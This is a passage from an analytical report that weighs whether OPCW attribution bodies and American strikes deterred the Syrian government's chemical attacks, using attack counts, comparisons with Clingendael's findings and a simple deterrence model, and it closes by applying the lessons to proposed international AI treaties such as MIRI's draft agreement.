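The timing within 2015 is less favourable to the JIM, because most of the fall in government attacks from their May peak came before the Security Council voted. The government carried out 84 recorded attacks between 1 January and 6 August, before the resolution, and ten in the rest of the year, or about two a month. The monthly figures before the vote were 16 in March, 16 in April, 30 in May, 10 in June and 7 in July.

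The locations of the attacks support the same conclusion. Many of the attacks that spring came during a rebel offensive in Idlib province, where GPPi counted 58 chlorine attacks between March and June. The last recorded attack of that wave in Idlib or neighbouring Hama was on 17 June, seven weeks before the vote, and neither province had another for ten months. These areas were among the best documented, so the lull there was probably real. The JIM could have caused it only if the Syrian government was already reacting to the prospect of an investigation.

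Attacks did fall substantially after the resolution itself. June and July together had 17 attacks, 11 of them with one of the two higher grades. From 7 August to the end of December, a period more than twice as long, there were ten, and only three had a higher grade. But seven of the ten had the lowest grade, and most took place around Damascus, Homs and Deir ez-Zor, where evidence was harder to collect than in Idlib. Some of the decline may therefore reflect where the attacks happened.

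The government's chemical attacks had also become less frequent before there was any body to name it as the attacker. GPPi recorded only six attacks in the seven months from September 2013 to March 2014, after the threat of American air strikes and the disarmament agreement. It recorded 24 in April 2014 alone, almost all in the three weeks before the OPCW announced the FFM. The number fell to five in June and July 2014 combined, then rose to ten in each of the next three months. The lull that began in 2015 lasted much longer than the summer 2014 lull, but changes of this size were not unusual.

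The counts are consistent with the JIM's creation having temporarily restrained attacks, but they do not show that it caused the whole fall from 84 attacks to ten.

### The rise after the first findings

The JIM first blamed the government in its report of 24 August 2016. The next recorded government attack came 13 days later, in the Sukkari district of Aleppo, and GPPi gave it the highest grade. From that report to the end of the JIM's mandate, the government carried out almost twice as many attacks a month, on average, as in the year before the report.

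Much of the increase came from the battle for Aleppo. GPPi recorded 25 attacks between 1 November and 12 December 2016, most of them in or around the city. Without those six weeks, the rate for the whole period would have been about three attacks a month, only slightly higher than before the findings. The count had also begun to rise before the report appeared, with five attacks in the first 12 days of August.

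It would therefore be wrong to say that naming the government made it attack more often, but being named did not stop it. The OPCW's Executive Council condemned the government's attacks on 11 November, and GPPi recorded another 22 over the next 31 days.

Attacks were uneven over the following year. Six took place from 7 April 2017, the date of the American missile strike, to the end of that month. There were none in May, one in June and eight in July. GPPi then recorded none between 20 August and 14 November, a period that covers the last two months of the JIM's work on Khan Shaykhun and the weeks when the Security Council was arguing over the JIM's renewal. The government may have been careful during those months, but a lull that long could also have been unrelated to the JIM.

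### After the mandate expired

GPPi lists an attack on Harasta, near Damascus, the day after the JIM's mandate expired. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the agent is unknown, another attack had taken place on 15 November while the JIM still existed, and GPPi lists only one more attack for the rest of the year.

The real increase came in 2018, when 20 of the final period's 23 attacks fell between 13 January and 21 March. Most of those 20 were part of the campaign to retake eastern Ghouta. The final period averaged 5.0 attacks a month, compared with 4.5 in the previous period, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few incidents. Without the lowest grade, the rate fell from 3.2 to 2.6. Choosing Douma as the end point also raises the average slightly, because it guarantees that the period ends with an attack.

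The contrast looks sharper over 90 days, with one attack before the mandate expired and 12 after, mostly because there were so few attacks in the autumn of 2017. The counts are not enough to establish whether the JIM's closure freed the government to use chemical weapons more often.

### Different chemicals, places and weapons

The number of attacks is a poor measure of the harm they did. The sarin attacks on Ghouta on 21 August 2013 make up just two entries but killed an estimated 1,400 people. GPPi lists 227 government attacks with chlorine, while medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths from it.

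Schneider and Lütkefend write that chlorine accounted for at least 89 per cent of all attacks, but their list supports that figure only for incidents where the chemical was identified. The agent is unknown in 81 of the government's 328 attacks. Chlorine is established in about 69 per cent of the 328, and it was probably used in many of the 81 too.

The government's choice of chemicals changed after disarmament. GPPi lists ten sarin attacks up to August 2013 and no chlorine attack before April 2014. Between the Ghouta attacks and December 2016, it lists only one sarin attack, a low-grade incident in February 2015. It then lists six in less than four months, from three on 12 December 2016 to Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and none after that.

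This sequence does not fit well with the idea that naming the government restrained it. The JIM's first findings blamed the government for using chlorine, and less than four months later the government used sarin again, which is more lethal and more clearly prohibited. The sarin attacks later stopped, which is some evidence of restraint. But they stopped after an American missile strike in April 2017, more than six months before the JIM published its finding on Khan Shaykhun.

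The attacks also moved around the country. Three-quarters of those between September and December 2016 were in Aleppo province, whereas 44 of the 57 from January 2017 onwards were in or around Damascus. The weapons changed with the location. Over the course of the war, aircraft dropped 92 per cent of the munitions used in the north-west and Aleppo, while ground launchers fired roughly the same share around Damascus. From at least January 2017, government forces there regularly fired improvised chlorine rockets in salvos of three to ten at targets up to about 2 km away.

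Every attack that the JIM or the IIT attributed to the government came from the air, so neither body blamed it for any of these rocket attacks. A ground-launched rocket is harder to attribute than a barrel bomb, because the rebels had rockets but no helicopters. Nothing in the record shows that the government changed weapons to avoid identification, and it went on dropping chlorine cylinders from helicopters, including on Douma. Still, much of its chemical warfare in 2017 and 2018 did not fit the pattern that the investigators had learned to recognise.

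### Alleged attacks after Douma

Schneider and Lütkefend wrote in February 2019 that there had been no new chlorine attack since Douma. *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) lists a later one as its last recorded attack, on 19 May 2019 at Kabanah, a hilltop position in Latakia province. They say the government fired chlorine-filled rockets at entrenched rebels there.

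The public evidence is thin. The health directorate in Idlib reported that four fighters from the Islamist alliance Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham had been treated for breathing problems, vomiting and a burning throat, according to the news site EA WorldView. About four months later, the United States announced that the government had used chlorine. *U.S. Alleges New Syrian Chlorine Attack* (Arms Control Association, 2019) cites a newspaper account of the American assessment, which put the number killed at four or more. If both accounts concern the same four men, at least one of them is wrong. The FFM was examining the allegation in 2019, according to McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, but the IIT has not attributed this attack or any other later than Douma.

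The Syrian government made the other major allegation, saying that shells filled with toxic gas had hit Aleppo on 24 November 2018. Early reports of the number of people in hospital ranged from 70 to 110. Opposition groups denied responsibility. The FFM sent a team to Syria three times in 2019, visited the three hospitals that had treated the casualties and interviewed doctors and witnesses. The front line was too close for the team to go to the impact area during its January visit to Aleppo.

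Nearly two years after the incident, the OPCW reported that the FFM could not establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon. Some patients might have inhaled a substance that irritated their airways and then dispersed. But the FFM could not link the munition fragments Syria supplied to the incident, and witnesses could not say where the substance had come from. The FFM's findings on Saraqib, where the government was the suspect, were also inconclusive.

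The number of attacks fell sharply after April 2018, even if the Kabanah allegation is true. GPPi's total rose by only 13 between its two counts, and some of those 13 may be older attacks that came to light late. Poor reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because rescuers and doctors in Idlib were by then experienced at documenting chemical attacks. However, the count stops in May 2020, four and a half years before Assad fell.

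The IIT published its first report in April 2020, almost 11 months after the attack on Kabanah, so its findings cannot have caused the decline. The June 2018 decision to create the IIT might have contributed. The counts also cannot show whether its later reports deterred attacks, because attacks had almost stopped by then.

### Weapons the government kept hidden

The Assad government's record on concealment barely improved after it was named as responsible for chemical attacks. Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration, 19 were still open when the government fell. According to OPCW (2024), the open issues concerned significant amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared, and declared weapons whose fate inspectors could not verify.

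Syria had declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons programme. In January 2026 the OPCW reported that more than 100 others might have been involved. By then inspectors had visited 15 of these suspected sites and four declared ones, and had concluded that at least two of the places they visited might have to be declared. Many of the other suspected sites may turn out to have played a minor part or none.

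Some early discoveries were nevertheless serious. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The UK Government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred that October to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site.

The first large find of munitions came in May 2026. A team searching high-priority sites in the northern coastal and central regions found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The team also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The chemicals were separate from the munitions, so the bombs and rockets may have been empty, but governments must declare munitions designed for chemical weapons even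 if they are empty.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 4 June that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). This supports the view that government forces carried out that attack, but does not prove it by itself, because finding such rockets in 2026 does not show who fired the ones used in 2013.

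The discoveries also do not show whether the government left these weapons out of its first declaration or produced some of them later. Either way, they stayed undeclared after the JIM's findings in 2016, the 90-day deadline in 2020, the suspension in 2021 and the recommended trade limits in 2023. The Assad government amended its declaration several times and settled a few issues, so outside pressure had some effect. But inspectors found these weapons only after a new government let them search.

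A complete inventory may no longer be possible. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Those strikes may have destroyed evidence along with munitions. Mohammad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine in May that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a 100 per cent accurate declaration. By June, his government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

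Destruction began that summer. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the state news agency.

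## Why the attacks continued and why they stopped

The Assad government did not stop its chemical attacks for lack of weapons. Inspectors found undeclared munitions and chemicals in Syria in 2026, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) treats further hidden stockpiles as a real possibility. Some of the munitions may have been empty, but the government could always get chlorine and needed little more than a cylinder and a helicopter to use it.

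Disarmament explains the changes in sarin use better. GPPi lists almost no sarin attacks in the three years after Syria agreed to disarm. But the government still had enough sarin for a new series of attacks between December 2016 and April 2017. Al-Monitor describes the destruction of bombs in 2026 as the first such effort since 2014, so no new round of disarmament coincided with the end of those attacks. The government may have used up its hidden sarin, but there is no public evidence that it did.

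The four remaining explanations are formal attribution, American threats and strikes, Russian pressure, and the course of the war. They can all be partly right, and Russian pressure in 2013 was largely a reaction to an American threat.

### The strikes came before the findings

The United States threatened or attacked the Syrian government over chemical weapons three times, each time without waiting for an international body to name the attacker.

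| Attack | American response | Formal attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Prepared air strikes, then dropped them when Syria agreed to disarm | None, because neither the JIM nor the IIT could examine the attack |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Fired 59 cruise missiles at Sha'irat airbase three days later | JIM, more than six months after the strike |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Struck government sites with Britain and France seven days later | IIT, almost five years after the strikes |

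The United States, Britain and France carried out strikes in response to the Douma attack a week before OPCW inspectors first reached one of the two buildings. If the strikes changed the Syrian government's behaviour, that change was not due to the JIM or the IIT, because the three governments had already decided for themselves who was responsible.

The IIT also came too late to have ended the attacks. Douma, the last attack in GPPi's 2019 list, took place 81 days before the Conference voted to have perpetrators named. There had been no recorded attack for seven weeks when Britain and its partners requested the special session, so the prospect of a new attribution body can at most have helped to keep the number of attacks low.

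The JIM existed early enough to influence the government, but the attacks continued after its findings.

### Clingendael's seven lulls

*Chemical weapons in Syria* (de Bruijne and van der Meer, 2018), published by the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, makes the best-known argument that force worked. It compares the dates of chemical attacks with those of diplomatic steps and military action to see which measures were followed by lulls.

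For 2012 to 2017, the researchers matched incidents from three sources. The Syrian Archive, a group that collects and checks videos of the war, had documented 212 attacks. The French foreign ministry had counted 130, and a UN commission of inquiry had verified 34. For 2017 and 2018, they added reports from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), which records political violence around the world. De Bruijne led ACLED's Syria team.

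The ACLED reports are weaker evidence because nobody had checked them against physical or digital evidence. ACLED had 19 alleged incidents for the first part of 2018, compared with five in the Syrian Archive. It also had no reports of sarin in 2017 or 2018, despite the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The researchers worried more about overreporting than underreporting, but thought the risk was limited, partly because most of the 2018 incidents had more than one source.

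They found seven drops in the number of attacks.

| Drop | Clingendael's explanation |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Unclear, though use may have been sporadic so early in the war |
| September 2013 | The American threat of force after Ghouta |
| Autumn 2014 | An OPCW statement that Syria's declared weapons had been shipped out or destroyed |
| November 2015 to January 2016 | An OPCW statement that the shipped weapons had also been destroyed |
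| April 2017 | The American strike after Khan Shaykhun |
| November 2017 | Probably the movement of government forces to the Damascus area after the Islamic State's defeat |
| April 2018 | The American, British and French strikes after Douma |

By this count, only one incident occurred in the five months after the OPCW's 2014 statement, and two in the nearly eight months after its January 2016 statement. Attacks increased from August 2016, the month after the OPCW said it suspected that Syria was hiding chemical agents. De Bruijne and van der Meer took this pattern as a sign that the government controlled its chemical weapons tightly and could stop using them when it chose. They thought OPCW activity might have led the government to pause attacks more or less voluntarily.

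They found the three lulls linked to American force more persuasive, because these followed the only three times the United States had attacked the Syrian government or been about to. They counted no incidents for two and a half months after the 2017 strike, and none after Douma up to early July 2018, when they finished their study.

The researchers considered two other explanations for these three lulls. One was that the government stopped because it had achieved its military aims. They objected that it was not winning in 2013 and that rebels in eastern Ghouta held on after April 2017. This objection holds for the first two lulls but not for the third, because Douma surrendered the morning after the attack. They argued that months of bombing and a successful ground offensive probably contributed more to the surrender than the gas did. Even if that is right, the government had what it wanted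 and no longer needed to gas Douma.

The other explanation was that Russia and Iran had told Assad to stop. De Bruijne and van der Meer pointed out that each American action followed months of chemical attacks, during which any pressure from these allies had failed. If the allies succeeded afterwards, they probably pushed harder because of the American action. This is a good argument for 2013, when Russia's role is well known. For 2017 and 2018 it is mostly speculation, because there is little public evidence of what Russia told Assad in private.

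They cautioned that correlation is not causation, that force "seems to have been proven" effective only for limited periods, and that a definitive answer might have to wait for Syrian archives and oral histories. They could not measure the effect of Western sanctions or private diplomacy. They still recommended that governments consider retaliatory strikes and respond to the earliest reports of an attack, because chemical attacks tended to come in clusters.

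### The same lulls in GPPi's list

GPPi published its larger list seven months later, and two of Clingendael's lulls look very different in it.

Schneider and Lütkefend list 22 government attacks from October to December 2014, when Clingendael recorded almost none. Thirteen of the 22 have GPPi's lowest grade for evidence, and half took place in Jobar, a Damascus district on the front line. Some of the 13 may not have been chemical attacks, but the nine with better evidence are still far too many to call the period a lull. The OPCW's statement therefore probably did not produce a pause.

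The evidence for a lull in 2016 is stronger. GPPi lists no government attack in February or March and 12 from April to July, nine of them with the lowest grade. But attacks had already become less frequent in the summer of 2015, months before the OPCW's statement in January, so the statement cannot have started the decline.

After the American strike of April 2017, GPPi's list has a much shorter pause than Clingendael's. The next attack it lists was on 22 April, 15 days after the strike, and three more followed by the end of the month. Three of these four have the lowest grade, so Clingendael's sources could easily have missed or rejected them. GPPi then lists nothing until 22 June, when Clingendael's lull also ends.

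Breaks that long also happened without a strike. These are all the breaks of more than 50 days between government attacks in GPPi's data.

| Last attack before the break | Next attack | Days | American action shortly before or during the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2012 | 19 March 2013 | 84 | No strike |
| 28 August 2013 | 23 December 2013 | 117 | Threat of air strikes |
| 31 January 2016 | 3 April 2016 | 63 | No strike |
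| 30 April 2017 | 22 June 2017 | 53 | Missile strike on 7 April |
| 19 August 2017 | 15 November 2017 | 88 | No strike |
| 7 April 2018 | 19 May 2019 | 407 | Strikes on 14 April 2018 |

The shortest of the six breaks followed the 2017 strike. The two longest followed the 2013 threat and the 2018 strikes, which is better evidence for Clingendael's argument, though the disarmament deal was also made in 2013 and eastern Ghouta also fell in 2018.

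The 2017 strike looks slightly more effective over a longer period. GPPi lists 62 government attacks in the 12 months before the strike and 39 in the 12 months after it. Each of those years included a major battle with many chemical attacks, first in Aleppo and then in eastern Ghouta. The strike may have contributed to the decline, but the count had previously changed by more than this without any American attack.

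The strongest evidence that the strikes mattered is the government's choice of chemical. The United States struck Syria after a sarin attack in April 2017, and GPPi lists no sarin attacks after that, though chlorine attacks continued. A year later the United States struck again after a chlorine attack, and chlorine attacks almost stopped too. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the strikes succeeded in "reestablishing deterrence". The pattern is what one would expect if the government avoided whichever chemical had most recently led to a strike. But it is based on only two strikes, and the second came when the battle around Damascus was nearly over.

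### How long one strike lasted

Days after the Douma attack, the American think tank Brookings published a commentary, *Can a one-off military strike deter Syria's Assad from using chemical weapons*, which argued that the 2017 strike had deterred Assad "only for a time". It cited figures from the Violations Documentation Center, which tracks civilian casualties. These showed that chemical attacks dropped after the strike and then resumed, and that a year later the government carried out another attack that killed dozens of people.

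FDD's *Assad Chemical Attack Shows Failure of U.S. Deterrence* (2018), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Syria, agreed that the effect had worn off. It argued that Assad had tested American resolve with chlorine attacks early in 2018 and met no response. GPPi's list supports the claim that he met no response, since attacks were frequent that winter and no strike came until after Douma. But it is hard to tell whether Assad was testing American resolve or just trying to capture eastern Ghouta, because either would have produced a series of small attacks. FDD also claimed that the 2017 strike deterred Assad for several months, but this can be true only of sarin, since GPPi lists eight attacks in July 2017 alone.

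Brookings also argued that the government would not have attacked Douma unless it thought it could withstand another round of missiles. This assumes that the government expected the attack to kill dozens of people. Chlorine attacks rarely killed that many, and those recorded over the whole war averaged fewer than one known death each. Whoever ordered the attack may have expected the United States to ignore it, like the others that year.

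The commentary predicted that Douma was unlikely to be Assad's last chemical attack. If the report from Kabanah is right, it was not the last, but the government never returned to regular use. The single strike in 2017 did not end the attacks. The second, larger strike in 2018 may have ended regular use, partly because it showed that the first was not an exception. The sources agree on little else about 2018, so the timing could also have been a coincidence.

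### What the government gained

The course of the war explains many of the peaks in chemical attacks. Attacks increased when rebels advanced in Hama in 2014 and in Idlib in 2015, and again when government forces closed in on Aleppo in 2016 and eastern Ghouta in 2018.

*Should the U.S. Carry Out Punitive Strikes* (Burke, 2019) tested this with ACLED's monthly data for 2017 to 2019. Burke, a journalist and former researcher on political violence, compared chemical attacks with territorial gains by rebels and by the government, battles, protests, low-level violence and events such as ceasefires. Only rebel gains were significantly correlated with chemical attacks. Burke concluded that the government used gas out of desperation, that it would ignore limited strikes, and that heavier strikes might increase chemical attacks by helping the rebels advance.

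The test covers less than three years, and Burke does not give the size of the correlation. The list of factors also leaves out the American strikes, so the conclusion about them is based on reasoning rather than statistics. Desperation fits the attacks in Hama and Idlib well, but in 2018 the government was winning around Damascus and still carried out many chemical attacks. It seems to have used gas whenever it wanted to break a town's resistance, whether it was losing or winning.

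According to GPPi, only three of the 58 chlorine attacks in the Idlib campaign between March and June 2015 hit places that the two sides were fighting over. As government forces retreated, they sent scarce helicopters to bomb towns further and further behind the front. Schneider and Lütkefend interpret this as collective punishment, meant to make civilians flee or turn against the rebels. They cite a survey in which up to 71 per cent of refugees from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence would accept a compromise with the government, compared with 35 per cent from areas left untouched. The survey covered all kinds of violence, so the effect of gas alone could be much smaller.

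In Douma, the government gained quickly from the chemical attack. *The Rationale* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) quotes the head of a women's centre in eastern Ghouta who called the attack "the knockout, after which we left the area". Local rescuers had counted more than 23,000 projectiles fired at eastern Ghouta and only 19 chlorine attacks, but many residents remembered the sarin of 2013 and feared gas more than shells. The city surrendered on 8 April, six days before the missile strikes, which could not reverse the government's capture of it.

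The fall of eastern Ghouta removed one of the main reasons for using gas near Damascus, but the war continued elsewhere. From late April 2019 the government fought to retake Idlib, in an offensive that had killed thousands of people and displaced hundreds of thousands by September. Similar fighting there in 2015 had brought dozens of chlorine attacks, but GPPi recorded only one during the 2019 offensive, at Kabanah in neighbouring Latakia.

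So the course of the war cannot easily explain the whole decline. Fear of another strike probably contributed, since the United States, Britain and France had by then said publicly that they would respond to any chemical attack, including one with chlorine. However, they did not strike after Kabanah, and the government still did not resume chemical attacks. With Russian help, it may have had enough conventional firepower that it did not need to risk using gas.

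### Credibility, motivation and assurance

Political scientists distinguish between threats meant to stop someone from doing something, such as using gas (deterrence), and threats meant to make someone do something, such as giving up a stockpile (compellence). They usually consider compellence harder, because the target has to give in publicly. Columbia SIPA's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), a summary of a chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, puts the historical success rate of compellence at only 35 per cent.

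In Syria the harder task went better. After the American president, Barack Obama, announced his "red line" in August 2012, GPPi lists 33 government attacks before Ghouta, eight of them with sarin. Yet within weeks of Ghouta, Assad agreed to join the Convention and surrender his declared weapons. Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf set out to explain the difference in their book *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2025). They argue that the success of a threat depends on three things:

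- credibility, or whether the target believes that the threat is real
- motivation, or how much each side has at stake
- assurance, or whether the target believes that it will be safe if it complies.

Assad was fighting for survival, while the United States wanted to uphold the norm against chemical weapons. In a talk on *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Knopf (2019) argued that Assad valued these weapons enough to use them even if outside powers carried out their threats. American warnings were unclear about which attacks they covered. And because Obama had called for Assad to leave power, Assad could reasonably think that the United States would try to remove him even if he never used gas.

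All three conditions changed after Ghouta. Knopf said in an interview with Abukins, of the Middlebury Institute, where Knopf teaches, that the American preparations frightened Russia more than they frightened Assad. Russia had allowed a UN-authorised intervention in Libya in 2011, which ended with Muammar Gaddafi overthrown and killed, and it did not want to lose its last real ally in the Middle East in the same way. It told Assad that it could not protect him unless he gave up his chemical weapons, and in effect promised to protect him if he did. Assad could now disarm without expecting to lose power.

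The demand was also easier to meet than it looked, because Assad could hand over what he had declared, hide the rest and keep chlorine. Inspectors could count the surrendered stockpile, whereas deterrence required the government to refrain from chemical attacks in every battle for years. The success of compellence is therefore less surprising and less complete than it first appears.

Knopf argues that the assurance became too strong under Donald Trump. The new administration focused on fighting the Islamic State and initially gave Assad the impression that he could use gas without being punished. Sarin attacks had resumed in December 2016, before Trump took office, so this can explain at most the attacks of early 2017.

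The authors call the usual American approach of talking tough, threatening air strikes and perhaps carrying out a few the "resolve plus bombs" formula. An earlier article from the project, *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), concluded that this had not been enough to change Syria's calculations in 2012 and 2013. Knopf told Abukins that even experts disagreed about what the 2017 strike had achieved. Some thought it had restored American credibility, and others called it a pinprick. He thinks Syria kept using chemical weapons until Assad believed he had won the war.

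In a review that shares the book's title, *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Quillen (2026) praises the book's account of the case but doubts that it can predict future ones, because an author with three factors to choose from can always find one that fits after the event. Quillen also says the book sometimes seems to assume that if Assad used sarin, he must have felt threatened. Both criticisms are fair. The theory describes 2013 well, but credibility, motivation and assurance all changed in the same few weeks, so nobody can tell from that case which mattered most.

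Assad's fall complicates the explanation that he used gas when his survival was at stake. If that were so, he should have been most likely to use it in late 2024, as rebels approached Damascus, but he didn't. The paper argues that deterrence was probably not the reason, because the United States was making no deterrent threats at the time, and points instead to the speed of the collapse and the weakness of the army. That is plausible, because a collapsing air force may be unable to mount a chemical attack. But as far as anyone knows, Assad didn't even try, and Quillen is right that this needs a better explanation.

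### A simple model

A small formula helps to separate the contribution of attribution from that of punishment. Suppose a government is considering a chemical attack. It is deterred when

p × q × C > G

where p is the probability that someone names it, q is the probability of punishment once it has been named, C is the cost of that punishment and G is what it gains from the attack. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Syria. The gain is 10 in every row.

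| Situation | Named (p) | Punished once named (q) | Cost (C) | Expected cost | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 40 | 2 | No |
| Naming becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 40 | 4 | No |
| Punishment becomes likely | 50% | 60% | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Both | 100% | 60% | 40 | 24 | Yes |

Perfect attribution only doubles the expected cost in the second row, which is still less than the gain from the attack. The probability of attribution cannot exceed 100 per cent, so better investigators cannot raise the expected cost above q × C. If q × C is less than the gain, no amount of evidence will deter the government.

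Attribution matters much more once punishment is likely. With q at 60 per cent, the government is deterred if the chance of being named is above about 42 per cent (10 divided by 24). Investigators who raised that chance from 30 to 50 per cent would deter an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead.

Two changes to the formula bring it closer to Syria's situation. The first is to account for delay, since a government that might lose a war next month has little reason to worry about a report due in several years. Suppose the punishment in the third row comes three years later and can hurt the government only if it is still in power. If the government sees a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving all three is about 34 per cent, so the expected punishment falls from 12 to about 4.

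The other is assurance. In the third row, the government faces a 30 per cent chance of punishment if it attacks. If it expects a 20 per cent chance of the same punishment even when it holds back, attacking raises the risk by only 10 percentage points and the expected punishment by 4, which is again too little to deter it. According to Moran, Bowen and Knopf, Assad was in this position before Ghouta because he thought the United States wanted to remove him anyway.

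In Syria, q was usually the weakest term. Russia's veto brought the chance of Security Council sanctions close to zero. Suspension by the OPCW was more likely but did the government little harm. Missile strikes did more harm, but they were rare. GPPi's 2019 list records 328 government chemical attacks during the war, and the United States fired missiles only twice, never over chlorine before Douma. The government could therefore reasonably expect no military punishment for a small chlorine attack, however clearly investigators could identify its helicopters.

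*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) develops a much fuller model for cyberattacks, with several possible attackers and a defender who sees only a noisy signal of who is responsible and wants to retaliate against the guilty one alone. *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, a summary in Kellogg Insight from the business school where Baliga teaches, reports that getting better at identifying the attacker is not enough by itself in that model either. The defender in the model is the victim, whereas the people gassed in Syria could not bomb an airbase and had to rely on foreign governments with much less at stake.

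The simple formula understates the case for attribution because it treats p and q as independent. A trusted finding can make punishment more likely by persuading hesitant governments, as the IIT's first report did before the vote to suspend Syria's rights. De Bruijne and van der Meer made a similar argument for the new OPCW mandate. They thought strikes needed independent attribution to win international support, and they wanted it faster because intelligence services had produced convincing evidence within days in both 2017 and 2018.

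### The best case for an effect

One argument in the investigators' favor is that the government never again attempted an attack on the scale of Ghouta, although it faced serious defeats in 2015. Brookings attributes this to the worldwide outcry and to nearly two weeks in which Assad and his allies did not know how hard the United States might hit them. From then on, the government mostly used chlorine, which is less lethal, and seems to have wanted to avoid notice.

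This is good evidence that exposure had consequences for Syria, but weaker evidence that formal attribution did. The UN team at Ghouta did not name an attacker, and videos that residents posted within hours caused the public outrage. The loss of the declared sarin stockpile also made another attack like Ghouta much harder to carry out. The later investigators may still have helped by making it likely that any large attack would lead to an official report blaming Syria.

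The government's denials are another sign that it cared about being named. It submitted technical reports to the JIM, gave changing accounts of its flights and accused rebels of staging attacks. Russia used several vetoes and much diplomatic effort to discredit the findings. The two governments would hardly have taken so much trouble if they had considered attribution harmless. But denying an attack is much easier than accepting the loss of a city, and denial can limit the damage of being named by giving friendly governments a reason to doubt the evidence. The denials show that being named did the government some harm, but they don't show that the harm was enough to stop an attack.

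Nobody knows how the government would have behaved without the investigators, because international teams were examining attacks in Syria from 2014 onwards and there is no comparable war without them. The JIM might have prevented some attacks in late 2015, or during the 88 days without an attack in the autumn of 2017, and those attacks would not appear in any dataset. That argument is reasonable, but the same reasoning could credit almost any policy with preventing attacks. The counts do rule out a strong effect, since the government carried out dozens of attacks after investigators had publicly blamed it.

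Syrian records could improve on these inferences. According to Jeles, Syria has given the OPCW roughly 100,000 documents. De Bruijne and van der Meer thought a definitive answer would need this kind of archive. An order to stop using sarin after the 2017 strike, or a warning to commanders about the JIM, would be far better evidence than a gap between two dates. The OPCW is searching the documents for hidden weapons and for the people who ordered attacks, so historians may have to look for orders to hold back.

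## What the Syrian record implies for an AI treaty body

No international body has the job of naming states that break an agreement limiting AI. In the United States, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and creates no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

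Ahmet Üzümcü was Director-General of the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, including the entire period when the JIM operated. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

### What the proposals would do about a breach

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training with between 10²²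 and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval. Members would also have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors could visit.

A member that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state for an explanation. If unsatisfied, the member could go to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body would compile the evidence, and the two governments would run their own investigations with access to everything the technical body had. The Council would then decide whether there had been a breach. It could order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

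The draft borrows its challenge inspections and much of its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the Convention's most important voting rule.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answering another member's concern | Within 10 days | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within 5 days |
| Starting a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Needs the consent of every Council member |
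| The accused state's vote on the inspection | None | Keeps its vote if it sits on the Council |
| Choosing the inspectors | The Director-General | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice | 12 months' notice |

The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or those of a friendly country. The consensus rule also appears to cover findings of a breach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still gives the Council control of challenge inspections and requires it to act unanimously.

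Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and they are probably right that neither would join a body that could outvote it. Their draft also provides a way around a blocked vote. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions on its own, and the Council reviews them afterwards. They call these actions a last resort and expect sanctions to come first, except in emergencies.

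This resembles the American missile strike of April 2017 more than it resembles the JIM, because a government would act on its own intelligence and the international judgement would come later. It might work against a small state without powerful allies. But if China blocked an inspection on its territory, the strongest remedy left to the United States would be to attack a nuclear power.

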